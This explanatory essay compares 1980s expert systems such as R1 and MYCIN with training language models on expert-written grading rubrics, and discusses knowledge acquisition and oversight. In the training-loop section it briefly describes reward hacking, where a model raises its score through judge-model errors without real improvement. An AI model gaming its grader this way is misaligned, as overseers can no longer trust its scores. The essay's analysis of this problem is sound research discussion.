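# What 1980s expert systems teach about overseeing AI models trained on expert-written grading criteria

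## How expert systems worked and how models are trained on experts' criteria

An expert system is a computer program that reaches conclusions by applying stored rules taken from human specialists. Researchers and companies built them through the 1970s and 1980s for jobs like recommending drugs or working out how the parts of a computer fit together. The builders, who came to call themselves knowledge engineers, questioned specialists and turned their answers into rules of the form "IF these things are true, THEN do this". A program's full set of rules is its rule base.

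Language models, the programs behind today's chatbots, get their general ability from enormous amounts of text rather than from a hand-written rule base. But developers now also have doctors, lawyers and engineers write down, question by question, what a good answer has to contain, and they train models to score well against those lists. As with expert systems, people are trying to steer a machine with specialists' knowledge written as short, explicit statements. Whether the trouble people had overseeing expert systems is any guide to overseeing these models depends a good deal on how each works.

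### One rule from R1

R1 was a program that configured computers for Digital Equipment Corporation, an American manufacturer. Digital offered so many options that most of the machines it sold were one of a kind, so somebody had to work out whether the parts in each order made a complete computer and where each part went. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University wrote R1 to do this, and describes its development in *The Formative Years* (1981). R1 took a customer's order, added any missing parts that the machine needed, and produced diagrams showing how the 90 or so components fitted together. Digital's manufacturing organisation used it regularly from January 1980.

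One of the rules that McDermott printed deals with a terminal multiplexer, a circuit board through which a number of terminals connect to one computer. Such boards plug into slotted frames called backplanes, on a connection that Digital called the Unibus. In slightly plainer English than the original, the rule runs:

IF

- the current task is putting Unibus boards into backplanes,
- and R1 has already picked the next board to place,
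- and that board is a terminal multiplexer,
- and the multiplexer has no panel space yet,
- and R1 knows what type of slot the board needs, and how many,
- and some backplane of the right type has that many slots free,
- and R1 knows the present load on that backplane,
- and R1 knows where the backplane sits in its box,

THEN switch to the task of verifying panel space for a multiplexer.

A multiplexer evidently needs room on a panel as well as slots in a backplane, and this rule makes R1 check the panel before it commits the slots, without placing the board itself. Checking the panel first is a small piece of know-how that configurers gain with experience.

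A separate program, called the interpreter, selects the rules and applies them to a store called working memory. Working memory holds descriptions of the parts on the order, the layout R1 has produced so far, and a marker for the current task. On each cycle the interpreter compares the conditions of every rule with working memory, finds the rules whose conditions all hold, picks one, and carries out its actions. Those actions change working memory, so a different set of rules qualifies on the next cycle. The rules are in no particular order, and none of them calls another.

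Often several rules qualify at once. McDermott found that it usually made no difference which one went first, but where it did, R1 relied heavily on a preference for the more specific rule. If one rule's match uses all the data that another's uses and more, the interpreter applies the one that uses more. Suppose R1 also had a general rule (invented here) that if it has picked a board and a suitable backplane has room, it should put the board in. For a multiplexer without panel space, both rules would qualify. The interpreter would apply the multiplexer rule first because it uses more facts about the situation, and R1 would then deal with the panel space. Once the multiplexer has its panel space, the fourth condition in the list above fails, so the multiplexer rule no longer qualifies and the general rule applies. The knowledge engineer can therefore handle an exception by adding a narrower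 rule, without changing the broad one.

By June 1980, R1 had 772 rules, up from about 250 in the prototype, as McDermott reports in *R1* (1980). Only 480 were about configuration itself; the others held more general knowledge that R1 needed to use those 480. Across 50 test orders, R1 averaged 1,056 rule applications and two and a half minutes of processor time per order. In principle, about three different rules could follow any given rule, so a program with looser conditions on its rules would have tried many sequences of steps that it then had to undo. R1's conditions were tight enough that it rarely had to undo a step, except when sequencing boards on the Unibus, where it sometimes had to try several arrangements.

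MYCIN, a program written by Stanford University researchers in the 1970s, recommended antibiotics and doses for patients with infections, based on a doctor's answers to its questions. In the *Annotated Typescript of a Sample MYCIN Consultation*, the program recommends ampicillin and gentamicin after 43 questions about a 34-year-old with meningitis. When the doctor types WHY in reply to a question, the program prints the rule that prompted the question.

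### From criteria to a score

The newer method starts from a criterion: one checkable statement about an answer, with a weight, written by or for an expert. The list of weighted criteria for one task or prompt is a rubric. Here is an invented one, for a user who writes that her father takes the blood thinner warfarin, has a headache, and wants to know if he can have ibuprofen:

- The answer warns that ibuprofen together with warfarin raises the risk of bleeding (weight 5).
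- The answer names paracetamol as the usual alternative (weight 3).
- The answer tells her to check with a pharmacist or doctor (weight 2).
- The answer tells her father to stop taking his warfarin (weight -5).

The last item has a negative weight because it describes a fault. A second language model, the judge model (often called the verifier in papers), takes the question, the answer and the rubric, and determines whether each criterion is true of the answer. The rubric and judge model together form a grader, which gives the answer a numerical score.

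Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give the formula that they use. Write $w_k$ for the weight of criterion $k$, and let $g_k$ be 1 if the judge model finds that the statement holds and 0 if it does not. The score is

$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k > 0} w_k\, g_k \;+\; \sum_{w_k < 0} |w_k|\,(1 - g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

The score is the total weight of the good things the answer does and the faults it avoids, divided by the total of all the weights, counting every weight as positive. It always lies between 0 and 1.

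The warfarin rubric totals 5 + 3 + 2 + 5 = 15 points. An answer that warns of bleeding and sends the user to a pharmacist, but names no alternative drug, earns 5 points for the warning, 2 for the referral and 5 for not telling the father to stop his warfarin. Its score is 12/15 = 0.80. If the same answer also told him to stop, it would lose the last 5 points and score 7/15 = 0.47.

Some effects of the formula are easy to miss when reading the criteria one at a time. An answer about an unrelated topic scores 5/15 = 0.33 because it avoids the fault. Points for good content can also make up for the fault. An answer that does all three good things but also gives the dangerous advice gets 10/15 = 0.67, while a harmless answer that only names paracetamol gets 8/15 = 0.53. Most doctors would presumably rank the harmless answer higher. An expert who wants the fault to outweigh everything else has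 to give it a large enough weight.

Instead of computing a weighted sum, a judge model can be given the whole rubric and asked for a single rating from 1 to 10. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025), an early paper on training with rubrics, compared the two approaches by testing the trained models on 1,000 cases from HealthBench, a benchmark of answers to health questions. The model trained on single ratings scored somewhat higher (0.319) than the model trained on weighted sums (0.298). But a single rating is less transparent, because it doesn't show which criteria earned the points.

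Rubrics also vary in how much experts contribute to them. Gunjal and colleagues had language models draft rubrics of 7 to 20 items each from reference answers, which they used as a substitute for an expert's guidance. Some of those answers came from people and some from stronger models.

### The training loop

A grader by itself only measures. To change a model, developers put the grader inside a loop:

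1. They give the model a prompt from a training set.
2. The model writes several answers. It picks words partly at random, so the answers differ. Gunjal and colleagues sampled 16 per prompt.
3. The judge model goes through the rubric for each answer.
4. The formula turns each set of judgments into a score.
5. The training program adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine what it writes, so that high-scoring answers become more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Then it moves on to the next prompt.

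Both papers update the model using Group Relative Policy Optimization, which compares each answer with the others in its group. Suppose the model produces four answers to the warfarin question, scoring 1.00, 0.80, 0.47 and 0.33. The average is 0.65, so the first two answers are above it by 0.35 and 0.15, and the other two are below it by 0.18 and 0.32. The standard version also divides these differences by the spread of the group's scores. The training program then makes the word choices that led to the first two answers more likely and those that led to the other two less likely. One such step changes the model very little. Mahmoud and colleagues made five passes over 12,519 medical prompts, each with its own rubric, to train a model with about seven billion parameters.

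Because only differences within a group count, a prompt on which every answer gets the same score teaches the model nothing. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* guide says that a model which never succeeds at a task cannot learn it this way. *Customize a model with reinforcement fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock*, from Amazon's cloud division, advises customers to train the model on worked examples first if the scores are consistently zero, and says that reinforcement fine-tuning may be unnecessary if they are above 95 per cent. The criteria select among answers that the model can already produce, and the expert never shows the model how to do the job during this training.

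The judge model also makes mistakes. When Mahmoud and colleagues compared candidate judges with the majority vote of three stronger models on medical answers, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the vote on 83 per cent of criteria and the more expensive GPT-OSS-120B on 92 per cent. Training reinforces whatever the judge model scores highly, so a model can raise its score without the improvement that the score was meant to measure. Researchers call this reward hacking.

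### Who trains models this way in late 2026

An expert-tuned model is a language model trained further to score well on graders built from experts' criteria. The large AI laboratories are the main buyers of these criteria. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 explains in *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 2026) that a computer can test code by running it, but no such test exists for a financial analysis or an advertisement. AI companies have therefore spent billions of dollars paying professionals to write down what doing the job well involves.

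Much of the work goes through intermediaries. One of them, Mercor, says about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week, and its clients have included OpenAI and Anthropic. 凤凰网 describes a Mercor project in which several hundred people, including a writer given the pseudonym Katya, wrote questions that a user might ask a chatbot, an ideal answer to each, and a detailed list of the standards that made the answer ideal. A single task took hours. Nobody told Katya whose model she was helping to train or for what purpose, and the managers spoke only of "the client". Recruiters advertise pay of $400 an hour for attorneys, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026).

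Firms that do not build models can still pay some providers to run the training loop using the firms' own grader, but OpenAI is closing its service. According to *Deprecations*, the service closed on 7 May 2026 to organisations that had never tuned a model, and remaining customers can start new training jobs only until 6 January 2027. Tuning with a customer's own grader has even less time left, because the OpenAI guide names o4-mini as the only model that customers can tune this way, and *Deprecations* set 23 October 2026 for shutting down o4-mini and the versions customers had made from it.

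Other companies have carried on or started up:

- Amazon's customers can tune one of Amazon's own models, Nova 2 Lite, and two open-weight models, meaning models whose parameters anyone can download. The customer writes the grader as a piece of code or as instructions to a judge model, and AWS recommends starting with only 100 to 200 examples.
- Microsoft's developer platform, Foundry, accepts graders that compare text, consult a judge model, run the customer's own code, or combine these by arithmetic. The mid-2026 guide, Microsoft's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, offers o4-mini to all customers and GPT-5 by invitation, an arrangement that Microsoft introduced in May.
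- Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, runs a service called Tinker, on which customers bring their data, their training code and their own way of scoring answers. *One Year of Tinker* (2026), from October, describes a growing service, with models of up to a trillion parameters.
- Together AI sells much the same thing for open models such as Qwen, GLM and Kimi, to judge by *Together Post-Training*. The customer writes the training loop and owns the result.

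Microsoft also offers this training to clients, through a service announced in *Frontier Tuning* (2026) and so far in private preview. Its engineers help a client set the criteria and then run the training on the client's own data. The accounting firm EY, one of the first clients, plans to give the resulting AI tax adviser to 75,000 of its staff.

Counting these services' customers would overstate how many models learn from written criteria, because the services also support other kinds of training. For example, the investment firm Bridgewater used Tinker to build a model that picks out relevant financial documents. Su, Zhu and colleagues trained it on expert-labelled examples, without a rubric (*Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks*, 2026).

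### What is still there when the system answers

R1 had the multiplexer rule in memory while it worked on an order. If the rule's conditions held, the interpreter applied it, and the diagram reflected the result. A configuration took about a thousand such steps, each applying a rule that a person had written and could read. If an engineer at Digital changed a rule in the evening, R1 used the new version for the next morning's orders.

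When a user asks an expert-tuned model about warfarin, the model answers without using the rubric or the judge model. In the experiments of Mahmoud and colleagues, the model isn't given the rubric during training either. It receives the prompt, and the expert's criteria affect it only through the score it gets after answering. Training makes small changes to billions of parameters, so rewriting a criterion afterward doesn't change the model.

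Rules and rubrics also differ in what they cover. R1's 480 configuration rules applied to any order for its machine, including new ones, whereas a rubric covers one prompt. A new user's question has no rubric, so the model's answer depends on what it carried over from the training questions. When Gunjal and colleagues tried the simpler approach of using one general rubric for every prompt, the resulting model scored 0.247 on their health test, compared with 0.298 when they used the same formula with a separate rubric for each prompt.

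Researchers can estimate how far a model has absorbed its criteria. Mahmoud and colleagues put the rubric into the model's instructions, had it write ten answers to each of 300 prompts, and then calculated how likely the model would have been to write those answers without the rubric. If the answers were equally likely with or without it, the model would be answering as if it always had the rubric. With the stronger judge model, the difference kept shrinking until the end of training. But this measure is an average over many prompts, so a reviewer can't use it to check whether the model absorbed the warning about bleeding.

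An operator can bring the criteria back by adding general ones to the model's instructions or by having a judge model screen answers before users see them. The training loop does not provide either of these additions, and each has its own costs and errors.

From here on, oversight means four tasks. Specifying means setting down what counts as a right answer, whether in rules or in weighted criteria. Checking includes verification, which tests whether a rule base or rubric is consistent and complete in itself, and validation, which tests whether the system's answers are good enough for its real task. Repairing means finding the cause of a wrong answer and changing the system so that the error does not come back. Deciding on use means settling whether to use the system at all, on which cases, and when to withdraw it.

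People specified and repaired R1 in the same way, by editing its rules, and a checker could look at those rules as well as the diagrams. With an expert-tuned model, the specialist writes criteria, the checker works from the model's answers, and a repair to the criteria takes effect only through another round of training. A company that never saw the criteria may decide whether to use the model, and the people who wrote them may, like Katya, not know which company that is.

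## Three views on whether the old lessons still apply

People who compare the two periods disagree about how many of the old lessons still apply. Some see AI companies paying for the same slow work of getting experts to write down what they know, and expect it to run into the same limits. Others think those limits applied to programs that contained only what someone had typed in, whereas a language model has already learned from a great deal of human writing before any specialist gets involved. A third group cares less about what the old programs could do than about people being able to read them, and wants to make that possible again.

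### Paying for expertise again

*Implications for AI Research* (Senator, 2026) compares the expert systems boom with the present one and reports that by 1985 companies were putting about $1 billion a year into expert systems. Several firms sold "shells", which were interpreters without rules. Shells were a poor business because most of the cost of an expert system came from getting specialists' knowledge and writing it down, and customers wanted that part done for them.

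In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel quotes the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who attributes rising benchmark scores partly to "billions of dollars spent paying PhDs, MDs, and other experts" to write questions, answers and reasoning for the skills being tested. On this view, AI companies are repeating the expert-systems programme on a much larger scale, with worked examples and criteria in place of rules.

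Patel thinks the spending shows that the companies expect their models to keep generalising poorly. A chain of suppliers builds practice environments in which a model learns tasks such as using a web browser or building a financial model in Excel. People don't have to rehearse every program they might use, and if models were about to start learning on the job as people do, this preparation would soon be pointless.

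One of Patel's examples is a biologist who looks at slides and decides whether a dot is a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only resembles one. An AI researcher at the same dinner said training a model to do this would be easy. Patel replies that nobody gains by building a training pipeline for the way one laboratory prepares its slides, and then another for the next small task, when the job involves a hundred such tasks a day. Senator similarly complains that 1980s programs for diagnosing diseases did little for doctors, because diagnosis is a small part of a doctor's work.

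Spending on training is weak evidence about how well models generalise. A company might pay for Excel training because it wants a better product this year, whatever its researchers expect of later models. It may also be cheaper to teach a common skill once than to have every copy of the model learn it again for each customer. Patel accepts this for browsers and other common tools, and bases the argument on skills specific to one company.

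Patel also made two testable claims. He said that models were becoming impressive quickly but useful only slowly. He also said that the AI companies' revenue was four orders of magnitude below what it would be if models could do what knowledge workers do, since those workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year.

Neither claim has held up well. In *Remote Labor Index* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues gave AI agents real freelance projects that clients had paid for, and counted how often the result was at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent met that standard on 2.5 per cent of projects in October 2025. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports 41.3 per cent for Fable 5.2, and about 21 per cent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Benjamin Todd's review of forecasts, *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated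 it* (October 2026), puts the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $100 billion a year by July 2026. That is 100 to 1,000 times smaller than tens of trillions, but Patel had expected revenue in the hundreds of billions only by 2030.

These figures don't show why the models improved. Scores on freelance projects would rise if models had become better at picking up unfamiliar work, or if the companies had paid for practice on many more kinds of work. So Patel, though too pessimistic about the models' usefulness, could still be right that they depend on preparation.

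Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward), gives a more general reason to doubt that expert knowledge is worth building in. *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) describes a pattern across 70 years of AI research. Researchers build what they know into a system, which helps at first, but progress levels off and a method that uses less human knowledge and far more computation eventually overtakes it. The program that beat the world chess champion in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand chess. In a speech recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical methods beat programs built on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. Sutton argues that computation keeps getting cheaper, and that encoding knowledge takes researchers' time away from methods that can use more of it.

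The essay doesn't discuss expert systems by name, but Sutton says in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* that living through the era of symbolic AI, the tradition that expert systems came from, had shaped it at least as much.

It is less clear whether language models fall on the winning or the losing side of this pattern. Many people cite the essay as a reason to build larger ones. When Patel interviewed Sutton for *Richard Sutton* in September 2025, Sutton agreed that language models use massive computation but called them "also a way of putting in lots of human knowledge", and expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them. In the Sequoia interview, Sutton described them as both a positive and a negative example of the lesson, and his former student Khurram Javed added that training data written by machines still depends on people, because an expert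 has to decide which data is good. Sutton and Javed have a stake in the answer, since they have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build the kind of learners they recommend.

Training on rubrics only partly fits Sutton's argument. The model learns by trial and error, as Sutton recommends, but its reward is based on a specialist's opinion, written down in advance, rather than on what happens as a result of its answer. For example, a grader gives the warfarin answer points for mentioning the risk of bleeding without finding out whether the father bled.

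### Starting from broad knowledge

R1 could not handle a new circuit board until a specialist wrote rules for it. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) identifies this dependence on specialists, known as the knowledge acquisition bottleneck, as the main limit on such systems. By contrast, a specialist who writes criteria for a language model only has to say which of its answers are better.

If that is right, the cost of building expert systems in the 1980s is a poor guide to the present. Specialists no longer have to supply everything the machine needs, including facts so obvious they would never think to mention them. They may even be able to train a model to do things they can't do themselves, because it is often easier to set a hard problem and check the answer than to solve it.

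*Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, takes the argument further. Forethought accepts that trained networks generalise badly. A network trained on chess can't play Go, for example, but the same learning algorithm can be run again to train one that masters Go. Forethought expects AI systems to take over AI research and find algorithms that learn from as few examples as a person needs, or fewer. Collecting examples of each job would then be quick. If 1,000 people doing a job recorded their screens and wore cameras for four months, they would produce over 300 years of experience in total.

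This is a forecast about algorithms nobody has built yet. Forethought's view of today's models is much closer to Patel's. It says current algorithms need a great deal of data and that what models learn by reinforcement still seems to transfer only to a limited extent. It also thinks it quite plausible that much of the measured improvement in algorithms really comes from better data. Much of that data comes from people, including former investment bankers whom OpenAI has reportedly paid to build financial models as demonstrations.

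A better precedent for doing without experts is AlphaZero, which learned chess and Go by playing against itself. It surpassed earlier programs built on human expertise, as Econlib noted in an early 2026 commentary on Sutton's essay. But no set of rules determines whether medical advice is good the way the rules of chess determine who has won.

Forethought expects AI systems to write the tests and rubrics for training their successors, with human experts contributing until they are no longer needed. That would remove the bottleneck, but specialists would no longer decide what counts as a right answer, and somebody would have to check criteria that no specialist had written. Forethought doesn't dwell on this consequence for oversight.

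### Bringing the rules back

The best-known attempt to write down knowledge on a large scale is Cyc, which Doug Lenat began in the 1980s to remedy expert systems' lack of common sense. Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, argue that a system people rely on should be able to explain each answer step by step and give the source of every fact and rule it used. Cyc does this, but they think language models do not.

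They illustrate the method with a person who sees their daughter take her first step. Is the person smiling? The program has rules such as these:

- People love their children.
- If someone you love achieves something significant, it makes you happy.
- A first step is a significant achievement.
- When something makes you happy, you smile.

An expert system infers that a person is smiling by chaining rules together, and that chain is the explanation. Someone who disagrees can point to the rule they think is wrong.

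The rules hold only by default, so the result is an argument, not a proof. Lenat and Marcus acknowledge that long chains can go wrong for this reason. If ten steps each hold 95 per cent of the time, independently, all ten hold only about 60 per cent of the time. A reader can find every step reasonable and still reach a wrong answer.

Building Cyc took 2,000 person-years over four decades, and by Lenat and Marcus's own account, its tens of millions of handwritten statements are often not broad or deep enough. They therefore propose joining the two technologies. A project with the Cleveland Clinic had already combined Cyc with statistics. Researchers had found correlations between genetic mutations and diseases, many of them spurious. For each correlation, Cyc looked for a causal chain that could explain it, such as one leading from a mutation through a protein to early osteoporosis. The chain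 usually implied something else that should be true of the patient, such as slightly raised vitamin D, which researchers could check in the records.

Some of the essay's evidence is out of date. It cites ChatGPT's failure to say whether Romeo dies in *Romeo and Juliet*, but such mistakes by a 2023 model are weak evidence about current models. The essay's point about sources doesn't depend on these mistakes, because a model that always got Romeo right would still not show which of its parameters the answer came from, or what text had shaped them.

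If the cost of writing entries by hand held back systems like Cyc, language models might write them instead. In *LLMs as Knowledge Workers*, Nirenburg, McShane and colleagues (2026) say that generative AI has "a trust problem" and knowledge-based AI "a cost problem", and they try to use one kind of AI to fix the other's problem. Their system, OntoAgent, has a hand-built dictionary of about 30,000 word senses, linked to about 9,000 concepts with formal properties. They gave it a short text about replacing a fuse in a ship's power panel. When a word was missing from the dictionary, the language model Claude 4.5 proposed an entry, which had to be consistent with the existing concepts.

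In the sentence "insert the fuse into the holder", "holder" had to mean something that a person could insert an object into. Claude looked at related words such as "socket" and "bracket", chose the existing concept of a container, and added that this container is used for holding. The experiment produced nine dictionary entries and two new concepts, all of which passed the automatic checks.

Passing the checks verifies an entry but doesn't validate it. The new concept of a power panel lists a circuit breaker among its parts, although the text mentions only fuses. OntoAgent had no concept of a fuse, so Claude filed the word under circuit breakers with a qualification, which was lost when the panel was defined. An electrician would object, since a blown fuse needs replacing and a tripped breaker only needs resetting. The entry passed because the check required only that a part be a physical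 object. Still, anyone who knows about fuses can read the entry and correct it, which is a fair, if unintended, demonstration of what Nirenburg and colleagues want from explicit knowledge. They haven't measured accuracy beyond this one text, or whether the method saves time.

A medical system has had a larger test. *Expertise Is What We Want* (Al-Dajani, Duchicela and colleagues, 2025) describes a program by the company Color Health that works out which tests a newly diagnosed cancer patient still needs before treatment. A language model first turns the published guidelines into logical rules, which experts review. For each patient, a language model then reads the medical records and answers the questions the rules depend on, such as whether the cancer has reached the lymph nodes, giving its reasons and citing sentences from the record. A doctor can correct these answers before ordinary code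 applies the rules, and then reviews the resulting list of tests.

The team ran the program on 100 patients with breast or colon cancer, once with the records up to diagnosis and once with those up to treatment. A doctor changed 2.1 per cent of the answers about the patients and 4.5 per cent of the items on the lists. Each run involved about 63 answers and 15 items, so on average the doctor changed more than one answer per run and two list items every three runs. The doctor worked for Color and saw the program's answer before giving an opinion, so any error the doctor missed counted as a success. The team says the program isn't accurate enough to work without supervision.

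The content of the doctor's corrections is more informative than their frequency. Over a third of the valid corrections to the answers involved dates, such as when the program treated a 56-year-old as over 65. Because the program asks about age separately, the doctor could see that mistake and fix it before it affected the recommendations. But 39 per cent of the corrections to the lists were matters of clinical judgment. In one case, the program recommended a scan because the patient had kidney failure and an enlarged heart, which it treated as signs that the cancer had spread to other organs. The doctor removed the scan because the cancer had not caused either condition. A better reading of the record might not have prevented this, and the authors expect doctors always to make some corrections of this kind. Writing out the rules made the disagreement visible, but the doctor had to settle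 it using judgment that the rules did not contain.

### Capability and oversight

Some of these disagreements are about what a system can do, and others are about whether people can specify, check and repair it. Patel and Forethought are arguing about how far a model can go beyond the work it has practised, which is a question of capability. Sutton's argument is also about capability. The winning chess programs contained nothing a grandmaster would recognise as an explanation, and Sutton doesn't count that against them.

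Nirenburg and colleagues are mainly concerned with oversight. They argue that nobody can isolate and correct a model's errors if those errors are spread over millions of parameters, and that a higher benchmark score does not solve this problem. Senator makes the same distinction when comparing the expert systems boom with the language model boom. Expert systems contained too little knowledge and cost too much to maintain, whereas language models contain a great deal of knowledge that nobody has curated and that people find difficult or impossible to examine.

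So a model can still have the second problem after the first is solved. Suppose a firm gives a model freelance projects, and the model does 41 per cent of them to a professional standard. That model is far more useful than one that manages 2.5 per cent, and the firm will want to use it for more things. But the firm still has to find out which 59 per cent of the projects fall short.

An AI system may keep improving and still surprise the people who rely on it. The Econlib commentary describes a model by the economist Joshua Gans in which an AI system's knowledge is a set of known points with gaps between them. Scaling up adds points and shrinks the average gap, so the average answer improves. But some wide gaps remain, and users run into them more often than the average suggests because a wide gap covers more questions than a narrow one. Users see an overall score, but they need to know how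 reliable the system is on their own question. Gans's model is theoretical and doesn't measure how often this happens in practice.

Readable rules make oversight easier only for the part of the work they govern. In Color's program, the code applied the rules exactly, but the list of tests could still be wrong if a language model had misread something in the record, such as the patient's age. A doctor who checked only the rules would have missed that error.

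The views therefore divide on questions that a general comparison of the two technologies can't settle:

- When a model already knows a field, how much does a specialist still have to write down, and is that the part specialists find hard to put into words?
- On a case that nobody foresaw, does the model's broad knowledge help, or does it only make a wrong answer more convincing?
- If specialists approve of a system's answers, or of its criteria, how much does that say about the next answer?
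- Does a high score on the criteria still mean good work after training has pushed the model towards that score?
- Can people find and repair the cause of an error, and keep doing so as the field changes, without rules they can read?
- If the people who write the criteria, train the model and use it all work for different organisations, which of them has to notice when it goes wrong?

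## Can experts write down what they know?

Knowledge acquisition, getting specialists' knowledge into a form that a machine can use, was the slow part of building an expert system. In *The Art of Artificial Intelligence* (1977), Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford University described it as a bottleneck, and the term became common. He argued that a program's skill comes mostly from its knowledge, and much less from its method of reasoning. If so, a better reasoning method would not help a team whose expert couldn't tell them what to put in the rules.

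The problem soon had its own research field. In *Knowledge Science and Technology* (2000), Brian Gaines recalls planning a workshop on it in 1986 for some 40 specialists and receiving about 120 papers and over 400 requests to attend.

To build an expert system, a knowledge engineer usually began by interviewing a specialist about the job. The engineer divided the job into subtasks and wrote a first set of rules from the specialist's answers and any manuals. The program then worked on a case, and the specialist reviewed the result. Wherever it was wrong, the engineer asked what the program should have done and which details of the case should have led it to do that.

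Some researchers tried to do without the engineer. TEIRESIAS let a doctor correct MYCIN's rules in conversation with the program. Tom Gruber's doctoral research, published as a book in 1989, used a program that followed experts through a task and prompted them to justify their decisions. In one experiment, a heart surgeon answered its questions about treating a patient. *Knowledge Acquisition*, a page on Gruber's website, notes that the program needed a fair amount of built-in knowledge about diagnosis before it could offer the surgeon a way to work on the case.

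### What R1's experts left out

R1 should have been an easy case, because Digital had manuals for the machine and Digital engineer Dick Caruso had already split the configuration job into subtasks and described what to do in each. McDermott spent several days at Digital, read two of the manuals, and phoned Caruso occasionally. Within about three person-months, he had a prototype with some 250 rules, and it configured simple orders correctly.

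R1 made mistakes on complicated orders. In the spring of 1979, McDermott guessed from the number and kind of mistakes that it had about half the knowledge it needed. By the end of September it had about 750 rules, which showed that in the spring it had been nearer a third of the way there. Dealing with special situations had taken twice as much knowledge as doing the basic job.

McDermott got the additional rules by giving R1 orders and showing the results to configuration experts. When an expert found a mistake, the two of them discussed it until they could say when R1's action was wrong and what it should do instead. One mistake usually led to several rules, the first to correct it and the others to cover related matters it had brought to the expert's mind. McDermott concluded that experts could supply this knowledge "only as they see from mistakes the program makes what knowledge is lacking".

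The experts were also wrong about when they had finished explaining. For two of the subtasks, they swore they had told McDermott everything relevant, so he wrote those parts as fixed procedures, which are harder to extend than rules. But there was more to add, and when McDermott and three colleagues later rewrote R1, they replaced the procedures with about 25 rules.

The same rewrite is a reason not to take the rule counts too literally. The new version did slightly more than the old one with only about 500 rules. The team had dropped roughly 100 rules that only checked whether a subtask was complete and 50 that looked up data about components, and had saved another 150 by removing repetition and simplifying. Some of the growth from 250 to 750 rules was therefore unnecessary. The prototype also had rules that checked whether subtasks were complete, so it is hard to say what the ratio would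 have been without any. But the experts' assurances were mistaken however the rules are counted.

### Why experts leave things out

Diana Forsythe, an anthropologist who began fieldwork in American AI laboratories in 1986, thought knowledge engineers misunderstood what they were collecting. They talked about "extracting" knowledge, as if it were already in the expert's head as sentences, and they generally preferred interviewing one expert to watching several at work. In *Engineering Knowledge* (1993), Forsythe argued that people's descriptions of their own work are incomplete and often mistaken. Much of what makes the work go well is habit or an understanding with colleagues, which neither the expert nor the engineer thinks of as knowledge.

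Forsythe didn't compare systems built from interviews with systems built from observation, so her fieldwork can't show how much observation would have helped. At Digital it might not have helped much, because an observer would have seen plenty of ordinary orders and had to wait for the unusual ones.

Paul Compton and Bob Jansen, two Australian researchers, offered a different explanation in *A Philosophical Basis for Knowledge Acquisition* (1990), drawing on experience with a program that interpreted thyroid tests. They argued that when experts are asked how they reached a conclusion, they justify it instead of reporting the process, and they fit the justification to the person asking and the alternatives under discussion. Suppose a doctor recommends paracetamol "because he's on warfarin". That is a good reason for choosing it over ibuprofen for this patient. But the general rule "IF the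 patient takes warfarin, THEN recommend paracetamol" is unsafe, because the next patient on warfarin may have liver failure. The doctor didn't mention that exception because nobody had raised the subject.

On this account, asking experts to be more thorough won't help much, because the relevant exceptions depend on cases that haven't come up. Compton and Jansen proposed a method they called ripple-down rules, which keeps each correction attached to its context. When the program gets a case wrong, the expert compares it with the earlier case that prompted the faulty rule and names a feature that distinguishes the two. The new rule then applies only where the old one would have. Gaines mentions that a researcher who encoded an oil company's procedure manual in 1991 independently found rules with exceptions the most natural form.

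Some experts' knowledge was much easier to write down. Gaines quotes a report from the drug company Eli Lilly about a program that monitored its fermentation tanks, which staff called "Phil in a box" after the resident expert. Within a few weeks, Phil was satisfied that the program reached the conclusions he would have reached from the same data, and it saved him 40 hours a month. The program needed only the routine part of his knowledge, because it paged him or an assistant whenever it found a problem or its conclusion was uncertain.

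### Is a criterion easier to write than a rule?

Writing grading criteria for a language model seems easier for a specialist than supplying rules for an expert system, since judging an answer is often easier than producing one.

An expert can choose the better of two answers without explaining why, but to write a rubric, the expert has to say what makes an answer better, in statements precise enough for a judge model to apply. The knowledge engineers of the 1980s demanded much the same of experts.

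An expert writing a rubric no longer has to say when each statement applies. R1's multiplexer rule needed eight conditions to specify when to use it. The criterion about ibuprofen and warfarin needs none, because it belongs to one question about one father. If Compton and Jansen were right that experts are good at justifying a conclusion in context and bad at generalising it, writing rubrics relies on what experts do well. *RubricRAG* (2026) provides some evidence for this. It compared human-written criteria at different levels of generality and found that those for a single question were better at telling good answers from bad.

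In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much of an expert's judgment fits into criteria. They used 317 million real judgments of 2.8 million texts, including an academic conference's decisions on papers, programmers' decisions to accept code, prizes, and readers' votes. For each of 42 prediction tasks, they trained one model to predict the verdict from a text's scores on written criteria and automatic checks, and another that was also given the text itself. If the second model predicts verdicts better, it has learned something from the text that the criteria leave out.

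A poor list of criteria would also produce such a gap. The team therefore used four search methods to find criteria that predicted the verdicts, then estimated how much the undiscovered ones might improve the predictions. The method resembles estimating the number of unseen species. If the latest search still turns up many new criteria, many more must remain.

In coding, mathematics, journalism and law, criteria captured at least 85 per cent of the preference that judges shared. In the fields where they captured less, including fiction and peer review, the figure was between 61 and 85 per cent. The share they missed varied by task, ranging from 8 to 26 per cent in mathematics. Gaps tended to appear where the work was novel, surprising or especially clear, and to be larger where more people judged it.

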